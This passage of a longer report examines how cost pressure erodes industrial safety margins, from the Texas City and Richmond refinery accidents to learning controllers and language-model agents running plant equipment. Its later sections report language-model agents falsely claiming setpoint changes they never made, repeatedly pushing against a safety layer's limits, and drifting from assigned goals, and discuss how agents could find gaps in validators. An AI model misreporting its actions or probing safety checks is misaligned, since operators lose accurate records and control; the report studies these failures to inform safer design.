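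*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) records that BP disagreed with parts of the board's report. BP's investigation did not identify past budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the budget cuts did not directly cause the tower to fill that morning but did affect which protections remained. An internal BP analysis in 2002 had already concluded that the refinery's integrity and reliability problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending".

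### Richmond, 2012

On 6 August 2012, an 8-inch (20-centimetre) pipe dating from 1976 burst in the crude unit of Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Sulphidation, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil corrode steel, had thinned its wall. Silicon in the steel slows this corrosion, but samples of the pipe contained very little, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB says Chevron's Richmond refinery knew of problems before fire*.

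Crude oil with more sulphur usually sells at a discount. If a refinery buys it, the purchasing department gets credit for the lower price, and the maintenance department deals with any extra corrosion. At Richmond, the board's investigators found that the crude had stayed within the unit's design limit for total sulphur. But its sulphur content had risen significantly over the years, which probably sped up the corrosion.

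To see how this can mislead, suppose a pipe can safely lose 5 millimetres of steel and corrodes at 0.1 millimetres a year. After 20 years, it should have another 30 years left. If a new crude then doubles the corrosion rate, it has only 15. An inspection plan based on the pipe's history would be wrong by half, although every batch of crude had met the sulphur limit. (These numbers are invented, and the real pipe's corrosion was more complicated.)

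Following its own internal recommendations would have prevented Chevron's accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* concludes that the company would then have replaced the carbon steel with a more resistant metal years earlier. The board's chairman said Chevron had failed to replace critical piping over a ten-year period, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB draft report says neglect led to Chevron Richmond refinery fire*.

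Chevron's central technical organisation also had a programme for preventing sulphidation failures. But the company had introduced it to its refineries only as a recommendation, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. The specialists who understood the corrosion could therefore advise a refinery to act but could not require it to.

When the pipe began to leak, managers kept the unit running and told workers to remove the pipe's insulation. California's workplace regulator said this led to the rupture. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire Incident Investigation* (2024) describes how hot oil escaped and formed a vapour cloud that engulfed 19 workers and ignited two minutes later. Eighteen escaped in time, firefighting gear protected the nineteenth, and none had serious injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people living nearby sought medical treatment.

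The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that decisions at the refinery favoured running the unit despite hazardous leaks, and that employees were reluctant to use their authority to stop work. These findings show that the refinery gave too much priority to continued operation, but they are weaker evidence of direct cost pressure than the budget records from Texas City.

### Does drift explain too much?

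Rasmussen's model fits both accidents, but it might fit almost any other. After an explosion, an investigator can search ten years of records for every saving that made it worse. If a company cuts its budget and has no accident, a supporter of the model can say that it is still drifting towards one. Nearly all refineries are under pressure to cut costs, and most don't have an explosion. Without comparing Texas City with those refineries, nobody can tell how much its cuts added to the risk.

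Another possible explanation is that the Texas City refinery had been dangerous all along. Accidents there had killed 23 people in the 30 years before the explosion, and overfilling the tower, which happened in 15 of 19 startups, could have been a long-standing habit rather than one that developed gradually.

Hindsight is a weaker objection when people recorded their warnings beforehand. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes a warning of a potential major incident from a 2002 study for BP, which followed more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

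These warnings show that people could see the danger in advance. Answering the critics fully would also require counting similar warnings at refineries that had no disaster.

The model is easier to test as a forecast that overdue inspections, disabled safeguards and leaks will increase when cost pressure rises, while production still looks healthy. The 52% rise in leaks at Texas City fits this forecast. A study that followed many plants and found no such increase under cost pressure would be evidence against the model.

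Drift is not inevitable. One BP refinery leader refused to make the full 25% cut of 1999, considering it unsafe because it followed years of earlier cuts.

### What changes when software makes the decisions?

Automation might have prevented the explosion at Texas City. The startup procedure called for automatic control of the valve that drained the tower, but an operator had closed the valve. Although the level gauge was wrong, it read well above the 50% target, so an automatic controller would presumably have opened the valve. An independent shutdown triggered by a high level could also have stopped the flow into the tower.

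Software can also handle some coupling. One optimiser covering both the column and the reactor in the earlier example could calculate that the steam saving would lose money. It would need a model of how the feed affects the reactor's temperature and an objective that included both units. Some maintenance models similarly plan for several machines together. Two optimisers with separate objectives would conflict just as two departments would.

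Optimisers also work much faster than organisations drift. Conditions at Texas City developed over years, which gave people time to do studies and surveys, even if managers did too little about the results. An optimiser that runs every four hours makes about 2,200 decisions a year, and could reach a new limit before anyone has inspected the effects of the last change. Similarly, Rasmussen worried in 1997 that information technology was coupling systems so closely that one decision could have rapid and widespread effects. He cited the role of computerised trading in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987.

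After a near miss, a crew may run a furnace cooler for a few months even if nobody changes the written limit. An optimiser whose model, objective and limits are unchanged will return to the same setting the next day. If executives lower its cost target by 25%, it will search for the cheapest permitted way to meet the new target. Unless engineers build in a way to refuse, it can't reject the cut as unsafe, as the BP refinery leader could.

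Using one objective at many sites makes mistakes happen together. Suppose each of ten refineries has a 10% chance of choosing a setting that corrodes a certain pipe unusually fast. If they choose independently, on average one will make the mistake, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If they all use the same software, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten will make the mistake. The company could then lose several refineries in the same year, though a single correction to the software would fix the setting at all ten.

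Companies can have this problem without an optimiser. After the Richmond fire, investigators examined piping from Chevron's El Segundo refinery, near Los Angeles. The same kind of corrosion had reduced one sample's wall from 8.2 to 3.0 millimetres at its thinnest point, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Cooperation with Cal OSHA CSB Releases Technical Report on Corrosion Found*.

Commercial pressure can also affect the people who check the software. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and found that pressure to deploy new technology quickly can displace governance and assurance. A controller that should protect a plant from drift may therefore go into service before anyone has tested it with the other units.

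Losing operators' informal caution has less predictable effects in a coupled plant, because that caution may protect another unit, such as one with a worn pump. But caution about one unit can also endanger another, as at Texas City, where protecting the furnace led operators to overfill the tower. Before automating a task, engineers need to ask operators why they depart from the procedure, then check what each departure protects and what it puts at risk in other units.

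## What happened when learning controllers ran industrial equipment?

Outsiders can check only a few of the cases in which a learning controller has run real industrial equipment, and even fewer of those measure wear. The Darmstadt heating network is one that does. In simulation, its reinforcement learning (RL) controller cut costs but ran the network's engines for much shorter stretches. On the real plant, the controller lost its cost advantage and let the water get too cold.

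### The Darmstadt heating network

The network supplies heat to the machines and building of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power (CHP) units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat only. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank. A second tank acts as a buffer between the equipment that makes heat and the equipment that uses it. The water should reach 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when only the building needs heat.

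Frequent starts wear out CHP units, so the manufacturer specifies an average run of at least three hours. Lademann and colleagues describe two precautions against short runs. The controller's reward subtracts the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, plus penalties for temperature errors, for switching equipment on and for runs that are too short. The software also removes the "off" option until a CHP unit has run for three hours, so the controller can't stop it sooner, even to save money.

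The penalties have no natural monetary value, so the team chose their weights relative to the money terms, using the plant's ordinary rule-based controller as a reference. The team then compared the learning controller with the rule-based one.

| | Simulation (90 days), rule-based | Simulation (90 days), RL | Real plant (3 days), rule-based | Real plant (3 days), RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
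| Shortfall in water temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Wear, measured by run length (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the RL controller cut operating costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target. Run length fell by 72%, so there were about 3.5 times as many starts per hour of running. The controller still obeyed the three-hour minimum, but its margin above that limit shrank from 12.6 hours to 1.4. A furnace optimiser that raises the average temperature from 588 to 597 °C reduces its margin in the same way.

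The reward in this case included wear, and the total reward still improved, so the saving justified the shorter runs under the designers' own weights. Whether it did for the owner depends on the actual cost of a start.

If the network delivers 50 kilowatts on average and one CHP unit runs for 1,500 of the 2,160 hours (the load and running hours are invented), a saving of 1.6 cents per kWh is worth about €1,730 over the 90 days. Shortening runs from 15.6 hours to 4.4 adds about 245 starts, so the change saves money overall only if each extra start does less than about €7 of damage that the maintenance charge doesn't already cover. Ahmed and colleagues put the damage per start at just over one cent for a domestic heat pump, but a gas engine with a generator could cost far more to start.

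The RL controller also left the second CHP unit off the whole time, both in simulation and on the real plant. A unit that never starts incurs no switching penalty and can't break the three-hour rule. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a controller can likewise avoid their penalty for compressor starts entirely by running the compressor continuously or never running it.

The idle unit makes the wear figures harder to interpret because Lademann and colleagues take the metric from a companion benchmark study and don't give its formula. If the average counts the idle unit as zero hours, the working unit's runs averaged 8.8 hours in simulation, still well short of 15.6. On the real plant they would have averaged 21.6 hours, almost twice the rule-based figure. Run length therefore fell in simulation under either reading, but the result of the real-plant comparison depends on how the idle unit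 was counted.

Measuring how long the engines run may also miss some of the wear. The controller kept the storage tank in constant use and often switched it between charging and discharging, which presumably works its valves and pumps harder. A penalty for switching equipment on might miss this too, because the storage never switched off.

### What three days on the real plant can show

On the real plant, the RL controller cost 3.6% more per kWh than the rule-based one and left the water 3.5 °C too cold, compared with 1.1 °C for the rule-based controller. Heating water to a lower temperature is usually cheaper, so the comparison probably understates the RL controller's extra cost. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a related effect in home heating and cooling, where model predictive control (MPC) did better than RL once the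 researchers adjusted the energy savings for the comfort provided.

Three days is too short a period to compare wear. One CHP unit has time for only six complete runs of 10.8 hours, so a difference of 0.4 hours between the controllers is not meaningful. The longer runs may even result from the cold water, since a controller that is always short of heat will rarely switch its engine off.

The two real tests also started from different conditions. If one began with a 5-cubic-metre tank 10 °C warmer, it would have had about 58 kWh of extra stored heat, which would hardly matter over 90 days but might over three. The team controlled the heat demand and the factory's electricity use, and normalised the metrics to make the tests easier to compare, but a small difference in cost could still come from the starting conditions.

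The simulation ran for long enough and gave both controllers the same start, but its model of the plant was imperfect. Lademann, Clement and colleagues report in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that, in one 24-hour check under the ordinary controller, the model underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6%. Another calibration reduced the errors to 5–6%, but several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges. That usually means a model is compensating for something it leaves out or for a faulty measurement. A controller trained in such a model can learn to exploit the model's errors, so part of the 18% saving may not have been achievable in the real plant.

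*Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains the team's results from the real and simulated runs. The monitoring script took readings every 60 seconds, which should be often enough to count starts directly if the files include each unit's operating state. The data also cover MPC and a market-based controller whose agents bid in a local auction, so a reader could check whether short runs occur only under RL.

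One research plant can't show how common this behaviour is elsewhere. It has more sensors than most factories, and Lademann and colleagues expect production plants to pose additional technical, organisational and economic difficulties. The simulated result shows that equipment can still run much closer to its limit when the reward includes wear and a minimum run length is enforced, but nobody has shown that these engines would fail sooner.

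A longer field test would help only if the weather or the production schedule made the equipment work hard. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) had an RL controller run the heating in an occupied house in Madrid near the end of the heating season, from 24 March to 5 April. Its reward counted only comfort and power use. The team let it act only every 30 minutes, partly to protect the heat pump from frequent starts. The controller kept the rooms mostly comfortable, but the spring sun often kept them warm with the heating valves shut, so the test gives little evidence of how the controller would affect the compressor in January.

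### Starting a hydropower machine

A pump turbine pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and generates power when the water runs back down. Starting one quickly is valuable because the grid may need the machine at short notice. Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of a reversible pump turbine*, trained an RL controller on a simulation of a 400-kilowatt laboratory machine. They then converted what it had learned into readable rules and ran them on the real machine. Start-up took over 30% less time than with conventional control.

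The main results are a faster start, faster synchronisation with the grid and earlier arrival at the target flow, none of which measures mechanical load. The simulation study that preceded the experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Hydropower* (2025), also reports its gains as start-up time and operating cost. A 30% faster start could be gentler or harsher on the machine, and the time alone doesn't show which.

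Another laboratory did measure the loads. For *Fatigue damage reduction in hydropower startups with machine learning*, Muser, Krymova and colleagues (2025) attached strain gauges to a reduced-scale Francis turbine, a common type in hydropower. They trained a neural network to predict the stress in the turbine from its speed, the opening of the vanes that admit water, and the water pressure. They then counted the stress cycles and converted them to fatigue damage with Miner's rule. A route-finding algorithm, rather than RL, searched for the start-up with the least total damage.

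They tested the result against four existing start-up sequences. The last column below shows how long the turbine would have to run at its most efficient setting to suffer as much damage as it does in one start.

| Start-up sequence | Damage in first round (% of conventional) | Damage in second round (% of conventional) | Equivalent running time, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 100 | 111 days |
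| Straight-line increase in speed and opening | 0.7 | 22.6 | 25 days |
| Two-stage increase | 1.6 | 1.4 | 39 hours |
| Follows the most efficient speed | 3.7 | 1.1 | 28 hours |
| Optimised for low damage | 0.3 (predicted) | 0.4 | 9.5 hours |

Some Francis turbines now start up to 500 times a year, compared with a few dozen before the 2000s. An estimated 150 years of smooth running would do about as much damage as 500 conventional starts, compared with about 200 days for 500 optimised starts. Smooth running does very little damage, so the 150-year figure sounds worse than it is. The estimate for each conventional start is also uncertain by about 71 days of smooth running either way.

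The straight-line sequence bears most directly on the RL experiment. Its designers opened the vanes as fast as the plant's limits allowed, to make the start short. It did less damage than the conventional start, which holds the turbine at full speed without load, vibrating strongly, while the generator synchronises. But it did about 60 times as much as the optimised sequence. A quicker start can therefore reduce wear and still be far from the gentlest one available. (Tubeuf and colleagues' simulation concerned starting the machine as a pump, so these ratios may not carry over.)

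Stress is difficult to measure. Damage from the straight-line start rose from 0.7% of the conventional figure in the first round to 22.6% in the second. Muser and colleagues note that different gauges worked properly in the two rounds, and that the real controls didn't follow the planned sequences exactly. In the first round, only two of the four gauges recorded consistently well. An optimiser that minimises stress at those two points can't account for a crack starting elsewhere, though the optimised sequence also did well in the second round, when different gauges were working.

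### A faster batch reactor

Batch processes allow a clearer test of speed against limits, because each batch has an end and researchers can count the constraint violations in it. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, simulated a reactor in which a liquid monomer turns into a polymer and gives off heat. One constraint limits the adiabatic temperature, which the contents would reach if cooling stopped and the remaining monomer reacted. Because this limit has a safety margin built in, an optimiser can run right up to it and still leave room for a cooling failure.

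Brandner and Lucia first let RL agents control the feed and cooling directly. They trained 288 agents with different settings and tested each on 50 batches. Only 58 agents finished all 50 within the five-hour limit per batch, and only two of those broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the states the researchers checked. The best agent broke them in 1.54% of states and was still slower than a manual recipe.

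The agents then had a narrower job, which was to choose only the 14 numbers in a chemical engineer's recipe, such as how quickly to increase the feed and what temperature to hold. The recipe fixed the order of the steps. These agents finished on average more than an hour sooner than the manual recipe and broke no constraints in 50 batches.

This is good evidence that production can speed up without breaking limits. Fifty clean batches are a small sample, though. An agent that broke a limit in one batch out of 17 on average would have about a 5% chance of completing all 50 without a violation. Counting violations also doesn't distinguish a reactor half a degree over its limit from one 20 degrees over, or show how close the clean batches came to their limits.

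The experiment didn't measure wear, so the faster recipe could have doubled the wear on a feed valve without affecting any reported result. The reward penalised large, sudden changes to the controls, partly because these can damage actuators such as valves, but the ten quantities tracked in the simulation were all masses or temperatures.

### Cooling a metal-processing plant

In a simulated cooling system, the learned controller appears to have reduced one kind of wear while using up margin. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) models the central cooling system of a real metal-processing plant. The controller can switch two chillers, three pumps and six cooling towers on or off every two minutes, and it adjusts the valves of two heat exchangers. Its reward penalises energy cost, temperature violations and each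 switching event.

Energy costs fell by 29% in the year used for training and by 15.7% in a later year the controller hadn't seen. The later saving is still large, but the difference suggests that savings measured on training data may overstate what a controller will save in other years.

To explain the savings, Stobert and colleagues examined a hot September day from the training year, when energy costs were 40% lower. The controller kept all three water circuits warmer than under the ordinary rules, but within the permitted limits, so the pumps, towers and chillers ran less often and for shorter periods. Fewer starts should reduce wear, but the controller also relied on short bursts from one of the two identical chillers, which could wear that machine out before the other. Counting that chiller's starts and running hours over a whole year would show which effect was larger.

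Warmer water also leaves the staff less time to act if a chiller trips, just as the furnace kept at 597 °C would reach its limit sooner than the one kept at 588 °C. But the team examined a day with unusually high savings, so the controller may usually raise the temperature by less.

### What accident records would miss

Accident records are unlikely to settle whether an optimiser has already harmed a plant in this way. Regulators mostly investigate events such as fires, injuries and large releases. The Richmond pipe drew a public investigation because it burst. If Chevron had found the thin wall during an inspection and replaced the pipe, the public would probably never have heard of it. Likewise, a factory that replaces a CHP engine after eight years instead of twelve has a larger maintenance bill but no accident to report.

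When worn equipment does cause an accident, investigators will probably first identify a physical cause, such as creep or corrosion. To connect the accident to an optimiser, they would need the history of the setpoints, the objective the software was using when it chose them, and an estimate of how operators would have run the plant instead. The furnace tube in the earlier creep example fails after about six years at 910 K. In that time, engineers might retrain or replace the software several times, and the people who chose its objective might leave.

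Companies may under-report damage from learning controllers, because they have commercial reasons to publish savings and legal reasons to be careful about publishing damage. Yokogawa's figures for the Fadhili gas plant, for example, covered amine, steam and power but not corrosion. Possible under-reporting isn't evidence that any particular harm has occurred.

There may also be too few plants running learning controllers for a serious effect to show. Lademann and colleagues say there are very few real-world studies of RL in industrial energy systems. Suppose 20 plants each run a learning controller for two years, and the controllers raise the risk of a major accident tenfold, from one in 1,000 years to one in 100 years at each plant. Across those 40 plant-years, the chance of seeing no major accident falls only from 96% to 67%, so a clean record would still be the most likely outcome.

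Automatic shutdowns would give an earlier signal. In the furnace example, moving closer to the limit raised demands on the shutdown system from one every ten years to one a year. Over the same 40 plant-years, demands would rise from about four to about 40, which would be hard to mistake for chance. Plants can log these events automatically, so a company could compare the years before and after it installed an optimiser without waiting for anything to break.

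## Do language-model agents respect a plant's limits?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads information about a plant and can issue commands, such as a new setpoint. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Industrial Agentic AI* that unverified decisions by such agents can damage equipment. Few agents control real plants yet, and some of the best evidence comes from an air-handling plant in South Korea. Agents there reached their target in most runs, but also requested many changes that the plant's safety software rejected, and sometimes reported changes they had not made.

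### Limits written in words

A numerical optimiser rejects any setting that it predicts will break a limit. A language model may receive the same limit only as a sentence in its prompt, such as "Keep the furnace below 600 °C". This instruction makes the model less likely to choose a hotter setting, but the way it generates replies doesn't rule one out.

A prompt can also include information that a numerical objective leaves out, such as last month's inspection report or an instruction to save fuel without shortening the life of the tubes. An agent could then protect equipment that nobody had written a formula for.

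*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested four language models on nine tasks based on the records of a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Each task could lead to a plausible mistake, such as blaming a fault for stops that the equipment's automatic control had caused. When the models had only the names and units of the measurements, they avoided the main mistake in about 60% of trials. This rose to 80% when they also had a description of the sensors, the links between machines, the operating limits and lessons from past incidents. The gain came mostly from tasks whose answers were stated in the description, so it is better evidence that the models used what they read than that they reasoned well about the plant.

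In one version of the test, the models could search the plant's operating journal, but they did so in only four of 80 diagnosis trials. Two tasks concerned incidents whose lessons were normally in the prompt. When Joo and Kim left those lessons only in the journal, average scores on the two tasks fell from 0.89 to 0.64 and from 1.02 to 0.86. Putting the journal entries in the prompt restored the scores. A note about a weak pipe may therefore have little effect if the agent has to decide to search a maintenance database to find it.

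### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Joo and Kim also let agents change setpoints on the plant, which dries and conditions air for a test chamber. Every command went through a safety layer of ordinary code outside the language model. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It also enforced limits on the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes.

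The agent succeeded in all eight runs that required it to bring the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success, and it succeeded in four. The two failed runs started with an unusually warm chamber, so the target may have been out of reach.

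The safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25 of them.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 |
| Refused: setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Refused: total change too large | 9 |
| Refused: single step too large | 1 |

Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were, so the agents had to learn this from refusals. The 41% refusal rate therefore does not by itself show disobedience. The agents sent 15 commands for forbidden setpoints in 14 runs, about one per run, which is roughly what trial and error would produce. In one run, the agent was refused a change to the drying rotor's setpoint and raised the permitted humidity setpoint ten seconds later. Eleven of the 15 commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature.

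The refusals for total change are more worrying. The agent could change the supply-air temperature by 3 °C in total, which would warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. That is normally enough to reach the target range, but less than the 0.6 °C in the instructions. In one run, the agent reached the limit and kept asking for more until five refusals in a row ended the run. By then, the refusals had given it repeated notice of the limit. A stricter test of obedience would state every limit in the prompt and count how often the agent still tried to cross one.

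These tasks also gave the agent no reason to run at a limit, because the goal was to reach a target range rather than maximise output. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% as the dew point approached the top of the range. An agent told to make the dew point as high as permitted would have had a reason to stay at the top of the range. The 12 successes are good evidence that an agent can steer real equipment to a target, but weak evidence of how it would behave if told to maximise throughput.

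### Reports of changes that never happened

Unlike a numerical optimiser, a language-model agent can describe its own actions, and the description can be wrong. In one of the temperature runs, the agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported five setpoint changes in that time, four of them with a value supposedly read back from the controller. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant. At least four of the 14 runs contained false reports of setpoint changes.

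Joo and Kim had two language models compare the factual claims in each response with the evidence the agent had at that point. When the agent ran on GLM-5.2, one of the largest models that anyone can download and run, 24–68% of the claims in a run were unsupported. The range was 4–19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data before every response. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the main judge and might have favoured its own answers, but the second judge's scores followed the same pattern from run to run.

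Unsupported claims were less common in two GLM-5.2 runs where the software included current readings in every prompt and repeated the request whenever the agent replied without using a tool. The share was 31–38%, compared with 47–59% in similar runs without these measures. The two runs were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

The false reports did no harm in a test chamber that was a fraction of a degree from its target, but they could in a furnace that is 3 °C below its limit and heating by 2 °C a minute. If the agent falsely reports that it has cut the fuel, the operators may work on something else during the minute and a half before the furnace reaches its limit. False reports could also mislead engineers who use the agent's account to estimate how much life a tube has left.

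Joo and Kim recommend using the safety layer's log as the record, because it contains only commands the layer received. But a safety layer can't correct a failure to act, and during those three hours it had no commands to block.

### Two goals that become one

Many plant objectives combine several aims, such as raising output while keeping temperature and wear within bounds. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep balancing such aims over time. It used four simple text simulations, none of an industrial plant, and two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per simulation. At every step, the model saw the full history, with a separate score for each aim, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

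| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, and GPT-4o mini too little |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Build up two totals, with diminishing returns to each | Both models tended to add to one total and neglect the other |

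In the third task, the model earned one point for each unit it added. If a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. GPT-4o mini began one run sensibly, then added more and more of the second quantity. At step 99 it added 325 units and earned 325 points, but that quantity was then 10,984 units above its target, for a penalty of about 110,000 points. The first quantity was only six units from its target.

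In one run of the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units to divide between two totals at each step, and from step 11 it gave them all to the first. Under the scoring formula, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the second total. The imbalance penalty at that final step was 460.

These models did badly on scores that already included the penalties, so adding a penalty for wear would not necessarily have helped them. This failure differs from Goodhart's law, in which an optimiser might wear out a furnace tube to raise output because doing so scores well on its objective. A better objective would change that behaviour.

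Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent answers, or their training may have favoured adding rewards together, which can make it acceptable to neglect one aim. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the run that ended out of control fits the first explanation, since the model added 310, 315, 320 and 325 units in steps 96 to 99.

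For *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and published examples of the patterns they found, along with the raw data, but gave no failure rates. Some runs stayed balanced to the end. In the fourth task, a hint that balancing was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's post about the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, reports that the models usually did not recover after such a switch. The design of the third task partly explains this. The models could add units but not remove them, and random changes lowered each quantity by only about one unit per step. An excess of 200 therefore could not disappear within the run, although the models could still have stopped adding units.

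No other team appears to have repeated the experiment, and today's leading models are far more capable than the two it used. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, provides some related evidence. All the agents it tested drifted from their assigned goal under adversarial pressure, but they drifted less when the goal was worded more strongly, and more capable models were generally more resistant. Newer models might therefore do better on *BioBlue*, but this is a guess.

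For a plant, the timing of the failures matters as much as their number. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for 41 steps before it began to push one upwards. The Korean agents received a prompt every ten minutes. At that pace, 41 steps would take almost seven hours, so a one-morning acceptance test would have missed the failure.

### An outside check on every action

Several designs from 2026 let a language model propose actions but leave the decision to other software. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes one for plants recovering from a fault. The agent receives the plant's condition, the fault and relevant facts from a plant database, and proposes an action in a fixed format. A validator accepts or rejects the action. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason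 and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a conventional safety routine takes over.

The validator can check a proposal in two ways. A symbolic check compares it with the plant's structure and rules, and rejects a command for a valve that doesn't exist or a change of operating mode that the plant doesn't permit. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't predict how the plant will respond. It could accept a reactor temperature that is within the permitted range but impossible to hold because the cooling is already at its maximum.

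A simulation check can catch that error. It copies the plant's current condition into a simulator, applies the proposed action, and accepts the action only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state quickly enough and stays there. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested proposals against interlocks (automatic rules that block unsafe combinations of actions), operating limits and a simulation. Agents using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini found valid recovery actions in time on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor.

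The tutorial lists the errors that each check should catch, but not how many it caught in practice. A count is available for the Korean plant, although its safety layer used rules and no simulation. Nine of the layer's 25 refusals depended on the total change over a run, so a validator that checked each command separately would probably have accepted those nine.

A validator can't catch a danger that is missing from both its rules and its simulation. Suppose an agent proposes running the furnace tube from the creep example at 910 K instead of 900 K, and the written limit is 920 K. The proposal passes the symbolic check because 910 is below 920, and it passes the simulation because the temperature settles quickly and the simulator doesn't track damage to the tube. The tube would still lose almost half its life. Similarly, a simulator that covers only one unit can't show that the unit's new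 setting would overload a flare it shares with another unit.

Repeated attempts add to this risk. If a validator wrongly accepts a random 2% of harmful proposals, an agent that makes ten has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting attempts according to how often the same kind of failure recurs. They propose this to reduce cost, but it would also give the agent fewer chances to find a gap in the validator.

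They also recommend that a rejection name the limit and the size of the breach, because this helps the agent find an acceptable action sooner. But an agent told that its proposal was 3 °C too hot may lower the next one by exactly 3 °C, which puts the plant right on the limit. This could use up the safety margin, much as a numerical optimiser does. Engineers could make the validator's limits stricter than the real ones, or add the mathematical safety filters that protect other kinds of controller.

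Vyas and colleagues expect language models to be most useful for faults that engineers did not list in advance, but a validator's rules and simulation are also most likely to be incomplete for those faults. The tutorial recommends comparing the plant's actual response with the simulated one when an action takes a long time. This could reveal a mistake within minutes or hours if it affects a temperature or a flow, but not if it makes a tube age twice as fast while every reading matches the simulation.

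## How can wear and remaining life be written into the optimisation?

A simulator that tracks only temperatures and flows will not show that a setting halves the life of a furnace tube. Engineers can add the tube's condition to the model and write the optimiser's objective or constraints to preserve it, an approach called health-aware control. *Experimental validation of methods*, a page from SUBPRO, a Norwegian research centre for subsea production, describes it as combining production optimisation with equipment health monitoring to earn as much as possible while preventing unexpected breakdowns.

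Engineers formulate the problem in three main ways.

| Formulation | What the optimiser does |
|---|---|
| Price on damage | Maximises profit minus a charge for the wear that each setting causes |
| Limit on damage | Maximises profit while keeping total wear below a set amount until the next maintenance stop |
| Joint planning | Chooses the maintenance times as well as the settings |

### Adding a health state

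All three need a running record of each machine's condition. Li, Pangborn and Kovalenko (2026), in *Energy-Aware Integrated Proactive Maintenance Planning and Production Scheduling*, simulated a factory that assembles battery packs and updated the health of its seven machines every hour:

> *h*(*k*+1) = *A* *h*(*k*) − *B* *u*(*k*) + *W* *m*(*k*)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the factory |
|---|---|---|
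| *h*(*k*) | A machine's health at hour *k* | 1 when new, 0 at failure |
| *A* | The share of its health that a machine keeps over an hour without work or maintenance | 1, so idle machines don't age |
| *u*(*k*) | Units processed in that hour | At most 20 to 40, depending on the machine |
| *B* | Health lost per unit processed | 0.0005 |
| *m*(*k*) | Whether a crew is maintaining the machine | 1 for yes, 0 for no |
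| *W* | Health restored by an hour of maintenance | 0.15 or 0.20, depending on the machine |

Suppose a machine with a health of 0.80 processes 20 units in an hour. It loses 0.01 (20 × 0.0005) and ends the hour at 0.79. If a crew then stops it for an hour of maintenance that restores 0.20, its health rises to 0.99. If *A* were slightly below 1, the machine would also age while idle, as batteries do.

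The equation assumes that every unit causes the same wear, however fast the machine runs. That may be reasonable for an assembly machine, but it is wrong for the furnace tube in the creep example, whose damage rises much faster than its output. For such parts, engineers have to replace *B* *u* with a curve based on the physics of the damage. Otherwise the optimisation won't account for the extra output the tube would produce over its life if it were run more gently.

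### Putting a price on wear

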